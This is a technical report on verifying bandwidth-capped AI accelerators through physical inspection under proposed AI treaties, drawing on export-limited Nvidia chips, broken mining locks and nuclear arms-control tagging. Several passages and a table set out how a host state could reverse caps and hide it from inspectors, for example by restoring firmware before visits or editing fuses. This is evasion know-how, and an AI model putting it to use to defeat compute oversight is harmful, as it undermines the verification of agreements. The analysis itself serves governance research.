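# Physical inspection and tamper evidence for capability-capped AI accelerators

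## What a capped accelerator is and what an inspector must establish

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic that machine learning needs, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centres. A capability-capped accelerator is one whose maker or owner has deliberately limited what it can do, most often by limiting how fast it can exchange data with other accelerators. Researchers first proposed such caps for export control and later for international agreements on AI. Their main attraction is that an inspector could in principle check a cap by examining the hardware, without learning what the hardware computes. This could determine whether a state that runs classified work on its machines accepts inspection.

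It is unclear whether the check would hold up against a state able to alter chips. Nobody appears to have published an inspection protocol for capped accelerators. Most of the relevant evidence comes from other fields, including nuclear arms control, attack tests on seals and the laboratory examination of chips.

### Why the links matter

An accelerator begins as a die, a piece of silicon. The manufacturer houses the die and its memory in a package and mounts the package on a circuit board. A typical server holds eight accelerators, a rack holds several servers, and a network joins the racks. The interconnect consists of the links that carry data between accelerators at all these levels.

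Links inside a package can carry much more data per millimetre of chip edge than links that leave it. *RailX* (2025), a network design for very large training systems, gives 1,317 gigabytes per second per millimetre inside the package, against at most 128 for advanced optical links to the outside. The outside links are still fast. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) describes a data-centre network that runs at 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second or more.

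Large training runs need these speeds because they spread one job over thousands of accelerators. In data parallelism, the developer copies the model onto many groups of accelerators and gives each group different data. Each group uses its data to calculate gradients, which are corrections to the model's numerical weights. The groups then pool and average their gradients, apply the same update, and start on the next batch. Slow pooling leaves expensive chips idle. *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023), a survey of very large chips, includes one calculation in which raising the link speed from 900 gigabytes to 2 terabytes per second cut theoretical training time by 36.9 per cent.

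Inference, the use of a finished model, needs far less bandwidth between groups than training does, because only text has to pass in and out. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated the difference for a "pod" of 128 accelerators with fast links to one another, using published details of Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. During training, the pod has to send out about 810 gigabytes of gradients every 6.2 seconds and receive as much back, or 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. For inference, it needs to take in roughly 85 kilobytes of text per second. The training rate is about 1.5 million times the inference rate, so a cap between them would allow inference while making large training runs impractically slow.

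A determined developer can narrow that gap by letting pods train alone for many steps before they pool their results, and by compressing the gradients in software. Scher and Thiergart allowed for a hundredfold reduction from each technique, which brings the requirement down to 13.1 megabytes per second. Their illustrative cap of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second would still slow such a run about a hundredfold. They acknowledge that the estimate is rough. The evidence for infrequent pooling came mainly from models of 150 million and 1.1 billion weights, far smaller than Llama, and the compression result came from fine-tuning, the adjustment of an already trained model. They also point out that a cap would do little against a training method that spent most of its computing on inference, for example to generate synthetic data.

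Loading the Llama model into a pod through a link capped this tightly would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would let the operator lift the cap at intervals, perhaps once every 48 hours. An inspector would then need to know how long the cap had been lifted, as well as how slow the link is when capped.

### The fixed set and its successors

The idea goes back to Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, who proposed a "fixed set" of chips in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). They looked for technical limits that could justify exempting chips from export control classes such as 3A090, which covers advanced computing chips and which the US government revised in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023). Capped accelerators involve the same exchange, with lighter controls in return for a less capable chip.

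*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how a fixed set would work. The manufacturer assembles chips into a pod and authorises each chip to connect only with the others in it. Data moves quickly inside the pod but very slowly across its boundary. The chips test themselves for changed firmware (the low-level software that configures a device at start-up) and for extra chips, and stop working if they find either. The paper also describes an adjustable cap. Chips check one another's cryptographic identities, and a regulator can change how many may connect. Accelerators in large clusters fail often enough to need regular replacement, but securely adding a new chip to a fixed set is still an unsolved problem.

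Scher and Thiergart based their design on the fixed set but moved the limit into the network. Their pod would sit behind equipment with a physical switch that allows either about 1 megabit per second or a normal speed such as 400 gigabits per second. Operators could fit this equipment to accelerators they already own, and inspectors could check the switch on visits and by camera. The design requires physical access to the data centre. Caps built in silicon, firmware or cabling differ a good deal in how easily a host can undo them.

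### Why a state might accept capped hardware for classified work

Most other ways of verifying an AI agreement require some view of the workloads themselves. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss tapping the network to intercept data passing between chips, and re-running declared workloads on trusted machines. They look for designs that would keep models, data and code confidential, but many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attack. O'Gara and colleagues regard military computing as especially sensitive because any monitoring device could also be used for espionage. They still presume that controls would have to cover military chips, because excluding them would leave room for misuse.

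One possible compromise uses capped hardware. The state that owns the accelerators (the host) declares a set of them for classified use and accepts that they cannot efficiently join in a large training run. In return, the inspector checks the cap without asking what the machines are doing. The host can still run inference, including on models it trained elsewhere, and do any training that fits inside a single pod. The other parties have to tolerate military uses of AI that they will never see. The compromise therefore suits an agreement that limits training, but would be of little use in one that limits how states use the models they already have.

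None of the published treaty proposals appears to combine a defence exemption, a cap and physical inspection. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would require states to register their AI chips (with serial numbers where available) and the associated interconnects, and to open declared sites to inspection. Its article on consolidating chips puts every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia accelerator) under monitoring and makes no exception for defence. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including this one. Seven include on-site inspectors, five include limits on bandwidth or latency, and four include both. Defence exemptions are not among its categories, though a survey of control measures could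 easily leave them out. The bargain is best treated as hypothetical, combining parts that researchers have so far discussed separately.

Negotiators would have to set the pod size and the training threshold together, because a large enough pod could cross the threshold with its external cap intact. The draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which they estimate 16 H100s would need about two years to reach. At the same efficiency, a pod of 128 would take about three months.

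### The four claims

Suppose that the parties have agreed on a cap. An inspector who stands in front of a particular accelerator then has four things to establish:

1. Identity: this is the item that the host declared.
2. Correct manufacture: the maker built the cap as the parties agreed, and it works.
3. Integrity: nobody has altered the accelerator or its cap since the inspector recorded a baseline, the description of the item in its compliant state.
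4. No bypass: no added path carries data round the cap.

Suppose an inspector measures a physical pattern in the silicon of accelerator 4417 and finds that it matches the baseline. This settles the chip's identity, but the factory may have left a fast link enabled, and the host may have loaded different firmware without disturbing the pattern or hidden a radio transmitter in the server. If a laboratory cuts open another chip from the same production batch and finds no flaw in its cap, that is good evidence about manufacture, but the machine labelled 4417 may contain a different chip, or the host may have modified the chip after delivery. An unbroken seal on the server is evidence of integrity since the day the inspector applied it, but the chip inside could still be the wrong one or badly made. If a search of the room finds no extra cable or transmitter, 4417's own links may still be running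 at full speed.

An inspector could check that a chip was manufactured correctly by matching a scan of its layout to its design, but Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem. O'Gara and colleagues describe how restrictions on the direct links between accelerators could be bypassed by sending data, more slowly, through the server's ordinary processor. Scher and Thiergart worry about covert radio devices, because about 500 megabits per second, roughly what a 5G phone can manage, might be enough for a pod to take part in distributed training. They suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a conductive shell that blocks radio signals.

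All four claims concern declared hardware. Accelerators that the host hides at another site are a separate problem, which Koopmanschap and Barten expect to become intractable first as the computing needed for a violation falls.

### Terms for tampering and identification

Engineers distinguish three kinds of tamper protection, which leave different amounts of work for an inspector. O'Gara and colleagues define a tamper-resistant device as one that raises the cost of an attack beyond the budgets of some, but not all, attackers. A tamper-responding device (they write "tamper-respondent") acts when it detects an attack, for example by erasing its cryptographic keys when someone opens the enclosure. A tamper-evident device lets an inspector detect an attack afterwards, quickly and cheaply, but does nothing to stop it, so it is worth little without inspections.

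The most demanding proposals rely on the device itself to respond to tampering. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), which sets out requirements for a processor that checks compliance on the device, calls for hardware that no one can bypass, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without leaving it permanently inoperable. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says that hardening later generations of chips could make physical inspections less necessary (CNAS, 2024). In late 2025, Scher and colleagues expected such mechanisms to need another two to five years of development and knew of no significant recent progress. Accelerators already in service must therefore rely more on inspection.

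Seals, tags and fingerprints are easy to confuse because one object can serve more than one purpose. A seal shows whether anyone has opened an item since the inspector sealed it. A tag identifies an individual item. The simplest tag is a serial number, but a host can copy it onto another board. A fingerprint is a measurable pattern that manufacturing variation leaves in a chip, and it can serve as a tag without anyone attaching anything. Identifying a chip does not establish that its cap is intact. O'Gara and colleagues likewise note that fingerprints taken from a chip's memory cells do not protect the rest of the chip against tampering.

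An accelerator can also identify itself by attestation, a statement about its identity or configuration that it signs with a secret key. If the host extracts the key, a different device can produce the same signature.

### A host that cannot afford to be caught

How much evidence the inspector needs depends on what the host is prepared to risk. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) introduced a model of an adversary who will break the rules in any way that helps but does not want to be caught. A protocol can deter this adversary without making cheating impossible if it is likely enough to expose cheating. CNAS uses a similar middle category for AI chips, between attackers who will spend little and fear discovery and those who will spend heavily and do not care who finds out.

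For capped accelerators, the model takes a strict form in which the host loses the whole bargain after one proven violation. Suppose the host gains G from undetected cheating and loses L if exposed. Cheating is then worthwhile only while the probability of detection is below G/(G + L). If L is nine times G, the break-even point is a 10 per cent chance of detection over the life of the scheme. The model does not apply to a state that has decided to leave the agreement, because that state no longer cares about exposure. Scher and Thiergart note that such a state could very easily remove network-based limits.

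A hypothetical classified data centre has 10,000 capped accelerators, all declared, in about 78 pods of 128. Inspectors may examine the hardware but may not see the workloads. If the host had to unlock every accelerator, inspectors would have 10,000 chances to find an altered one. However, O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could act as bridges, carrying averaged gradients between clusters that are supposed to be separate. If one bridge per pod were enough, the host would need to alter about 78 accelerators, less than 1 per cent of the total.

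## How caps are made and what happened to similar commercial locks

How hard those 78 accelerators would be to alter depends on where the cap is. A maker can leave fast links out of the die, disable them with fuses, leave them unwired on the package or board, or limit them in firmware. An operator can instead limit the network equipment around unmodified accelerators. Nobody appears to have tested whether an inspector could detect an altered cap, so the traces of alteration described below are mostly inferred from how the hardware works.

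### Caps inside the accelerator

A fast link needs its own transmitters and receivers on the die. If the designer leaves them out, the host cannot add them afterwards and would have to substitute a different chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) says that hardware typically takes years to design and manufacture, and that very few factories can make the most advanced kinds. An inspector could also discover the wrong silicon in the package by identifying or imaging the chip.

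Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card released in 2022, lacks NVLink, the company's fast direct link between accelerators. Nvidia said it left the link out because it needed the space for other circuits. The card still exchanges data with the server's processor through a PCI Express connection, at up to about 32 gigabytes per second in each direction. That is roughly 250,000 times the limit that Scher and Thiergart suggested for a whole pod of 128 accelerators. Leaving out NVLink permanently removes the fastest link, but the slower links that remain still need a cap.

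Fuses let a maker sell one die as several products. The chip reads its fuses at start-up, and their state determines which functions it enables. Manufacturers already use them to sell partly defective chips as lower grades. Before shipping a capped accelerator, the maker would set the fuses that disable some of its links. The link circuits would still be on the chip, so the host would not need a new chip to use them. It would have to change the fuses, change the circuit that reads them, or disturb the reading at start-up.

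Changing a fuse or its circuit takes a laboratory that can open the package, edit microscopic structures and return the chip to working order. These edits should leave damage that an inspector could find by imaging the silicon, though the inspection might have to destroy the chip. Disturbing the chip at start-up might leave no mark, but the host would have to do it again at every restart. Programming a fuse is irreversible, so the cap is safer if programming disables the link. If programming enables the link, a host that gained access to the programming function could lift the cap without editing the chip's structures.

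The maker can also build a die with working links and leave them unconnected. The package may lack the metal tracks to carry signals out, or the board may lack the tracks and connectors to carry them further. To lift a board-level cap, the host would move the package to a new board, which a well-equipped repair workshop can do. Moving a bare die to a new package is much harder, because the die has thousands of tiny contacts and, in most data-centre accelerators, shares the package with stacks of memory. Either transplant should leave fresh solder, an unfamiliar layout or missing serial numbers. An inspector with photographs and X-rays of the original would have a good chance of noticing, unless the host had copied the board closely and hidden the extra tracks in its inner layers.

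Firmware caps are the easiest to install. O'Gara and colleagues point out that some controls would need no new hardware design, because changes to firmware or drivers could use security features that chips already have. One such feature, Secure Boot, lets a device start only with firmware that carries the maker's digital signature. (Ordinary software can also slow a link, as a bandwidth limiter published in 2026 does.) To lift a signed firmware cap, the host needs either a flaw in the signature check or the maker's signing key. Finding a flaw may take a skilled team months, but the host can then load the same altered firmware on all 10,000 accelerators with almost no extra work. A state whose own industry makes the chips might demand the key instead.

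Altered firmware may also leave no trace. The host can restore the approved version before each visit, and the device's memory will then match the baseline. An inspector would need a record that the host could not rewrite, such as a counter that goes up with every firmware change and cannot be set back.

### Caps in the network equipment

Scher and Thiergart expect that engineers could use existing technology to develop their switch, which has settings of about 1 megabit and 400 gigabits per second, in less than two years. They say unplugging cables would also work but may not be a good long-term arrangement. Using slower standard cables would not be enough, because ordinary Ethernet cables typically carry at least 1 gigabit per second, a thousand times the proposed limit.

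A technician can lift this cap within seconds by moving the switch or plugging in a cable, and can reverse the change just as quickly before an inspection. The change may leave no mark on the hardware, so the evidence has to come from cameras, seals or a log inside the device. Scher and Thiergart call for regular inspections at random times. They also propose monitoring the supply of network equipment so that a host cannot install faster parts that look like the approved model.

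*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a cheaper version, intended to verify that data centres are only running finished models. Operators would first replace the cables between racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes per second, with connections of about 100 megabytes per second. Simple devices would then tap the cables and confirm that each rack sends and receives no more than about 100 kilobytes per second. The essay bases this figure on Google, which by its estimate had the equivalent of 3 million H100s in late 2025 and processed 480 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a month. That is about 6,200 tokens, or roughly 20 kilobytes, per second for a rack of 100 H100-equivalents. The essay concludes that governments could introduce such limits securely with a year's preparation.

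The two proposals arrive at similar limits by different routes, which suggests that text inference can work through a very narrow link. But Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that a tight cap might rule out models that produce images or video, and they suggest restricting some pods to text and giving others more oversight. A host that wanted capped accelerators for classified work on satellite images or video would probably find either option hard to accept.

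Scher and Thiergart also checked whether a host could get around the cap by splitting the model between pods. In pipeline parallelism, each pod holds a few layers of the model and passes its intermediate results to the next. Although these results are much smaller than a full set of gradients, a link of 125 kilobytes per second could carry them for only about 12.5 tokens per second in a model designed to suit the method. A hundredfold improvement from compression and other techniques would raise this to 1,250 tokens per second, still about 2,000 times slower than the training of Llama 3.1.

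The periods when the operator lifts the cap to load a model may be a bigger weakness. At 400 gigabits per second, the Llama model would load in about 16 seconds. One minute at that speed would carry 3 terabytes, about 140 times as much as the capped link carries in 48 hours. A cheating host could exploit this only if pods could train for days without exchanging results. Scher and Thiergart assumed pods would exchange results about every 100 training steps, or roughly every ten minutes. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* cites work in which developers trained specialised sub-models separately for about 10,000 H100-hours before merging them, with good results. A pod of 128 H100s would take a little over three days to do that much training. If the method works for the largest models, the host could merge its pods' results during ordinary loading periods.

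Allowing fast traffic only into the pod would help, because loading a model does not require sending anything out quickly. But if the host could compress an update a hundredfold, to about 8 gigabytes, it could still send the update out through the 1-megabit link in 18 hours. Scher and Thiergart suggest a separate limit for each direction and estimate that a pod generating text sends out only about 17 kilobytes per second. At that speed, the same update would take five and a half days. An agreement would probably need this tighter outward limit and a reliable record of every change in the switch's position.

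Reinforcement learning poses a more basic difficulty because part of it is inference, which the cap permits. A model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developer uses the best ones to update the model. Only the updates require more than inference. In the essay's scenario, a developer produces the attempts on its declared machines, 95 per cent of the total, and calculates the updates on a hidden 5 per cent. Sending a 3-gigabyte sub-model to a capped rack would take about eight hours, a delay the author considers tolerable. The proposed remedies include recomputing a sample of the machines' outputs, wiping their memory every few minutes, and checking that declared work accounts for nearly all their computing. In a later addition, the author expects some of these methods to be workable at short notice. But a state that chose capped hardware to keep inspectors away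 from classified workloads could hardly agree to have its outputs recomputed.

### Nvidia's export-limited accelerators

The closest commercial precedent for a capped accelerator is a series of chips that Nvidia made for China. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency responsible for export controls, introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips. Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, explained that the requirement covered only chips that reached both 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 gigabytes per second of communication with other chips. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, but a version that fell below either one would not be restricted.

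Nvidia chose to reduce the link speed. By November 2022 it was offering the A800, whose link ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, according to a Chinese distributor's specifications reported by The Express Tribune. In March 2023 it followed with the H800, a version of the H100 whose link ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900.

The rule's wording gave Nvidia a reason to put the limit in hardware. The Federal Register text covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the restricted speed, so a limit that software could remove might not have exempted a chip. An Nvidia spokesperson told AI Business that the A800's hardware ensured compliance and that the chip "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit (*Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*).

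How Nvidia disabled the links is not public. The A100 has twelve NVLink connections of 50 gigabytes per second each, so the A800's speed corresponds to eight of them, and the H800's to eight of the H100's eighteen. This suggests that Nvidia switched off whole links rather than slowing them all down. The A800 also appeared too quickly for Nvidia to have designed a new die in response to the rule. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* quotes an analyst who thought, based on the published specifications, that the A800 looked like a repackaged A100. Either fuses on existing dies or missing connections in the package would fit this evidence. The article also suggests, without technical evidence, that Nvidia may have used something like the mining limiter on its gaming cards.

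Nobody appears to have reported publicly that an A800 or H800 had been restored to full speed, but this is only weak evidence that the caps were secure. A company or state that had done it would have had good reason to keep quiet, and buyers could often manage without full speed. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers arranged the work to suit the slower NVLink connections inside each server, while the network between the servers ran at normal speed. The caps were also far milder than those proposed for treaties. A single A800 could exchange about 3 million times as much data per second as Scher and Thiergart would allow a pod of 128 accelerators to send.

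The US government abandoned the link-speed threshold within about a year. According to Fortune (2023), it acted against the modified chips in October 2023 because they might still strengthen China's military. The revised rule, also in the Federal Register, removed the paragraph that contained the threshold. According to Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*, the main category now covers chips with a total processing performance of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92. Total processing performance is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the operations in bits. Performance density is that figure divided by the die area in square millimetres.

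Nvidia then designed the H20, which has the full 900 gigabytes per second of NVLink but only about 15 per cent of the H100's computing speed at 16 bits. Its total processing performance is about 2,370 and its density about 2.9. In *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) told exporters to count the area of the whole logic die, so circuits that a maker has disabled would still count as area and lower the density. In April 2025 the US government also required a licence for the H20 and for other chips that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. In July it said it would grant such licences.

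An H20 would not work as a capped accelerator under a treaty that limited interconnects, because Nvidia restored the links it had cut in the A800. We can also learn little about inspection from this episode, because under the 2022 rule officials took a chip's speed to be the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. That may be adequate for a company that answers to US law and wants to keep selling, but a treaty inspector would be checking hardware that had been held for years by a host with a reason to alter it.

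### Consumer locks and rebuilt cards

Much more is publicly known about locks on gaming cards, because the people who broke them usually announced it. In February 2021 Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Miners had been buying up gaming cards, and Nvidia wanted them to buy a separate product instead. The company said the limiter depended on a secure exchange between the driver, the firmware and the chip, and that users could not remove it.

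The limiter failed within three weeks because of Nvidia's mistake. In March 2021 the company published a test driver containing internal development code that lifted the limit in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver and put a revised limiter on further models from May. By August, independent mining software was running the limited cards at about 70 per cent of their unrestricted mining speed. In May 2022 NiceHash, a mining company, announced that its program had restored full speed on nearly all the limited cards.

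The signed, supposedly secure combination of driver, firmware and silicon lasted about 15 months against people who relied mainly on patience and never had to open a chip. The mining programs ran as ordinary software, so an inspector who examined one of these cards the next day would probably have found nothing wrong. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, which ended most of the interest in the lock.

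Users have upgraded some graphics cards by changing only the firmware. AMD released the Radeon HD 6950 in December 2010 as a cheaper version of the HD 6970, with some of its processing units disabled. Within about two weeks, enthusiasts had shown that many of the cards would run as an HD 6970 with that model's firmware installed. In 2016, buyers found that some early Radeon RX 480 cards sold with 4 gigabytes of memory had 8 gigabytes, and that different firmware unlocked the rest. In both cases the maker had sold complete hardware restricted by software, probably because this was quicker or cheaper than producing two versions.

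Chinese workshops have gone further and rebuilt cards physically. After the October 2023 export rules restricted sales of the RTX 4090 to China, they began removing the processors and memory chips from these cards and soldering them to new boards that fit more easily into servers. By early 2025 sellers were offering rebuilt 4090s with 48 gigabytes of memory instead of the original 24. O'Gara and colleagues note that some customers elsewhere have bought gaming cards in large numbers and connected them to train AI models, in breach of Nvidia's terms.

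The rebuilt cards are good evidence that a board is a weak place for a cap. Businesses rather than state laboratories did the work, and did it often enough to sell the results. Nvidia had limited the 4090's memory through the chips it fitted to the board, and the workshops removed that limit by making a new board. They did not add an NVLink connection, because the 4090's die has none. A host would find it harder to change the memory of a data-centre accelerator, because an H100's memory chips are inside the package, while the 4090's sit separately on the board. A rebuilt 4090 looks plainly different from the original, so an inspector with a photograph of the factory board should recognise it at once.

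In these cases, firmware and driver locks were among the quickest to fail, lasting between two weeks and 15 months. Board-level locks failed once rebuilding the boards became profitable enough. There is no comparable public case of someone reversing a fuse on a modern accelerator or adding a link to a die. This order matches what the engineering would suggest, but the cases don't test the layers equally. Makers designed the consumer locks to separate markets and accepted some leakage. Hobbyists and miners rarely own circuit-editing equipment, so they would have tried software first anyway.

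Miners also faced no inspectors. They could run unlocked cards openly, whereas a host under inspection would have to conceal every altered machine for years, so some methods that worked well for miners would be too conspicuous for a treaty violator. But a state could spend far more on a few dozen chips than any miner could spend on a warehouse of them. The commercial record therefore gives reason to distrust firmware caps, but it cannot establish that a fuse would withstand a state. Arms-control negotiators have similarly disputed whether a converted weapon could be converted back.

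### How far circuit editing threatens a fuse

The main argument that fuses might be secure is that modern circuits are too small to alter easily. Engineers use a focused ion beam to cut and reconnect wires when they repair prototype chips, and an attacker could use the same tool to bypass a lock. Petrie argues that this is very difficult on AI accelerators made with processes below about 7 nanometres. (These names refer to generations of manufacturing technology and no longer give the size of any particular feature.) The smallest structures on such chips are finer than the most common ion-beam tools can resolve. Petrie supports this argument with a study of the tools' limitations at the 14-nanometre generation.

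Petrie proposes embedding thousands of small security blocks in each accelerator, each controlling an operation the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data. A block stops its operation unless it has recently received a valid cryptographic licence. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the adjacent circuits. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5 per cent of a die like the H100's. The proposal is a design on paper, and Petrie reports no attack on a working chip.

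An ordinary fuse cap has much less of this protection. A few fuses may control all the links on a chip, in which case a few edits, or even one, might be enough to defeat it. The structures involved may also be larger than the transistors in Petrie's argument, because fuses usually take up much more space than transistors and the wires in a chip's upper layers are coarser than those at the bottom. A designer could bury the vulnerable connections among the smallest structures, but the process generation does not guarantee this. Results from the 14-nanometre generation therefore do not show how exposed a fuse is on a particular accelerator.

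The number of chips also matters. Petrie mainly aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, principally by a secret non-state project with perhaps $1 billion to spend. At 1,000 edits per chip, 10,000 chips would require 10 million successful edits. By contrast, the host in the hypothetical data centre needs about 78 bridges, which would require about 390 edits if each fuse cap took five. A state could assign its best laboratory to that task for a year, and it might have finer instruments than the common ones that the argument about resolution assumes.

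If only one edit attempt in ten left a working accelerator, the host would ruin about 700 accelerators to obtain 78 bridges. That is 7 per cent of the declared stock, and inspectors who tracked every broken accelerator would ask about the losses. The host could avoid this by practising on undeclared chips of the same model.

Circuit editing is only one way to defeat a fuse. Petrie considers attacks that use voltage changes or lasers to make a chip skip a security check. These attacks are usually unreliable against a single mechanism, and an attacker facing Petrie's design would have to succeed against thousands of blocks. But if the chip reads a fuse once at start-up, the host can keep trying and may need to succeed only once, and small circuits do little to prevent this.

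A maker could strengthen a cap by adopting the redundancy in Petrie's design. Every link could contain many separate circuits that enforce the limit, placed among the circuits that carry the data, so that no single edit would restore full speed. Petrie also prefers to build the cryptographic keys permanently into the chip's circuitry, because keys written into one-time programmable elements after manufacture leave more room for accidental or deliberate misconfiguration. This is also a reason to hard-wire a cap rather than set it with fuses. A permanent cap would need no licences, which would suit a classified site. Petrie's blocks have to send out about 10 kilobytes of data to obtain a licence, and Petrie acknowledges that this could worry the operators of isolated data centres.

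Such a design would take years to reach data centres, and inspectors would still have to confirm that the factory had followed it. Petrie recommends auditing the design and dismantling a sample of finished chips. For accelerators already in service, the realistic ways to cap them are network equipment, firmware and whatever fuses their makers have set. The table lists the traces that reversing each kind of cap would probably leave, inferred from the engineering and the commercial cases above.

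| Cap | Where the limit resides | How a host could reverse it | Expected trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links left out of the die | The silicon design | Only by substituting a different chip; slower remaining links may offer a way round | A different die, which identification or imaging could reveal |
| Links disabled by fuses | One-time programmable elements on the die | Laboratory editing of the chip, or a disturbance at each start-up | Damage to the package and silicon after editing; possibly none after a disturbance |
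| Links not wired on the package or board | Missing tracks or connectors | A workshop can replace a board; replacing a package is much harder | New solder, a changed layout or missing serial numbers, unless the host has made a close copy |
| Firmware lock | Software stored on the device | A flaw in the signature check or the maker's key; then cheap to repeat on every device | Possibly none if the host restores the approved version, unless a permanent counter records the change |
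| Limit in network equipment | A switch, cable or limiter outside the server | A technician can do it in seconds | A changed switch position or cable while the cap is off; afterwards only camera footage, a broken seal or a device log |

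## What arms-control tagging and conversion rules achieved

The longest record of states checking each other's modified hardware comes from nuclear arms control. American and Soviet inspectors began visiting each other's missile sites in 1988 under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of missiles. Inspections continued under START I and New START, which limited long-range missiles, their launchers and heavy bombers. The inspectors identified weapons by serial number, and the far more secure tags that American laboratories had developed ended up in storage. New START also led to a long dispute over weapons that the United States said it had converted and Russia said could be converted back.

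### Serial numbers and inspection quotas

The New START treaty, which came into force in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia each to 800 launchers and heavy bombers, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 1,550 deployed warheads. A launcher is a silo, a vehicle or a submarine tube that fires a missile. By September 2017, the United States had 800 launchers and bombers and Russia had 790, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

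Every missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the host applied the identifier with its own technology and chose its size. The host gave the other side a list of the identifiers and could not change an identifier later. If a missile was stored in a canister, the host marked the missile's first stage and repeated the identifier on the canister. For a deployed missile, it also put the identifier on or near the launcher. Inspectors had the right to read the identifiers, but only from a position their escort chose.

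Under this system, a host could have painted the same number on two missiles, but it would have had difficulty hiding the second one. The Deep Cuts Commission (2023), a group of arms-control specialists, judged that each side could probably count the other's missiles, launchers and bombers with fairly high confidence by satellite and other national means. The identifiers allowed inspectors to follow individual weapons from one visit to the next. A missile whose number was missing from the list, or the same number in two places, would have been evidence of a violation.

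New START allowed each side ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with non-deployed ones. START I had allowed 28, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, but some New START inspections covered what had previously taken two. There were also fewer sites to inspect. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts 35 in Russia, compared with 70 in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan under START I.

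Inspectors named the site only after they had entered the country, and the host then had to restrict movements there. If inspectors wanted to visit a second site on the same trip, the host had up to 24 hours to take them to it. This was short notice for moving or rebuilding a missile, but it would be ample for reloading approved firmware or unplugging a cable.

The host also had to report changes between visits. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the two countries exchanged about 1,800 notifications in the first year, including one whenever an American heavy bomber left the country for more than 24 hours. The Arms Control Association counted more than 14,700 notifications and 252 inspections by February 2018. Two countries using their full quotas of 18 inspections a year would reach exactly 252 in seven years.

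### Monitoring the factory gate

The INF Treaty used a more intrusive method at two factories. Each side could station up to 30 inspectors at one plant in the other's territory, where they monitored the exits day and night. The Americans went to Votkinsk, in Russia, and the Soviets to Magna, in Utah. According to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, monitoring began in July 1988 and ended on 31 May 2001, when the treaty's inspection rights expired. START I also provided for monitoring at factory gates, but New START did not.

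Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still making intercontinental missiles, which the treaty allowed. Inspectors therefore needed to identify the missile inside a closed railcar. The United States built an X-ray system called CargoScan to image each railcar that left with a missile. The Moscow Times (2015) describes CargoScan as the only part of INF verification to fall behind schedule, because the technology was complex and the two sides took a long time to agree on the details. American opponents of the treaty used the delay to argue that the agreement could not be verified.

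The two governments authorised the equipment in December 1989, but the Soviets still objected to how it would operate. According to the official history published by the Federation of American Scientists, the Americans agreed to technical and procedural changes that kept the system within its agreed limits. CargoScan was working by the end of March 1990, some 20 months after the first inspectors arrived. It was essentially an X-ray machine for railcars, and the plant was no longer supposed to be making the banned missile. An instrument for examining chips in a classified data centre would probably take at least as long to negotiate.

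### Sandia's reflective particle tag

While they negotiated START I in the late 1980s, American officials wanted a tag that a host could neither copy nor move to another weapon. The leading candidate was the reflective particle tag, which Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, developed and the US government demonstrated to the Soviet delegation in 1989. Hill, Dreasei and colleagues (1994), in *Tagging RDT&E*, a contractor's report for the US Defense Nuclear Agency, describe the tag and how they tested it. The improved version works as follows:

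1. An inspector prepares and marks a small area on the item, then daubs on a clear liquid polymer mixed with flakes of micaceous hematite, a shiny iron oxide.
2. A portable ultraviolet lamp hardens the polymer and fixes the flakes at random positions and angles.
3. The inspector places a reader over the tag. The reader lights the tag from 20 directions in turn, while a small camera records an image for each.
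4. A computer stores the images as the baseline.
5. At the next visit the inspector takes a new set of images, and the computer calculates how closely they match the baseline. A score above a set threshold means that it is the same tag.
6. The inspector examines the tag through a video microscope for signs of cutting or lifting.

The flakes make the tag hard to copy. Each one reflects light like a tiny mirror, so it looks bright from some directions and dark from others. A photograph reproduces only one of the 20 patterns. To match them all, a forger would have to set thousands of microscopic flakes in the right places and at the right angles. Even the maker of the original tag cannot do this deliberately, because the flakes settle randomly.

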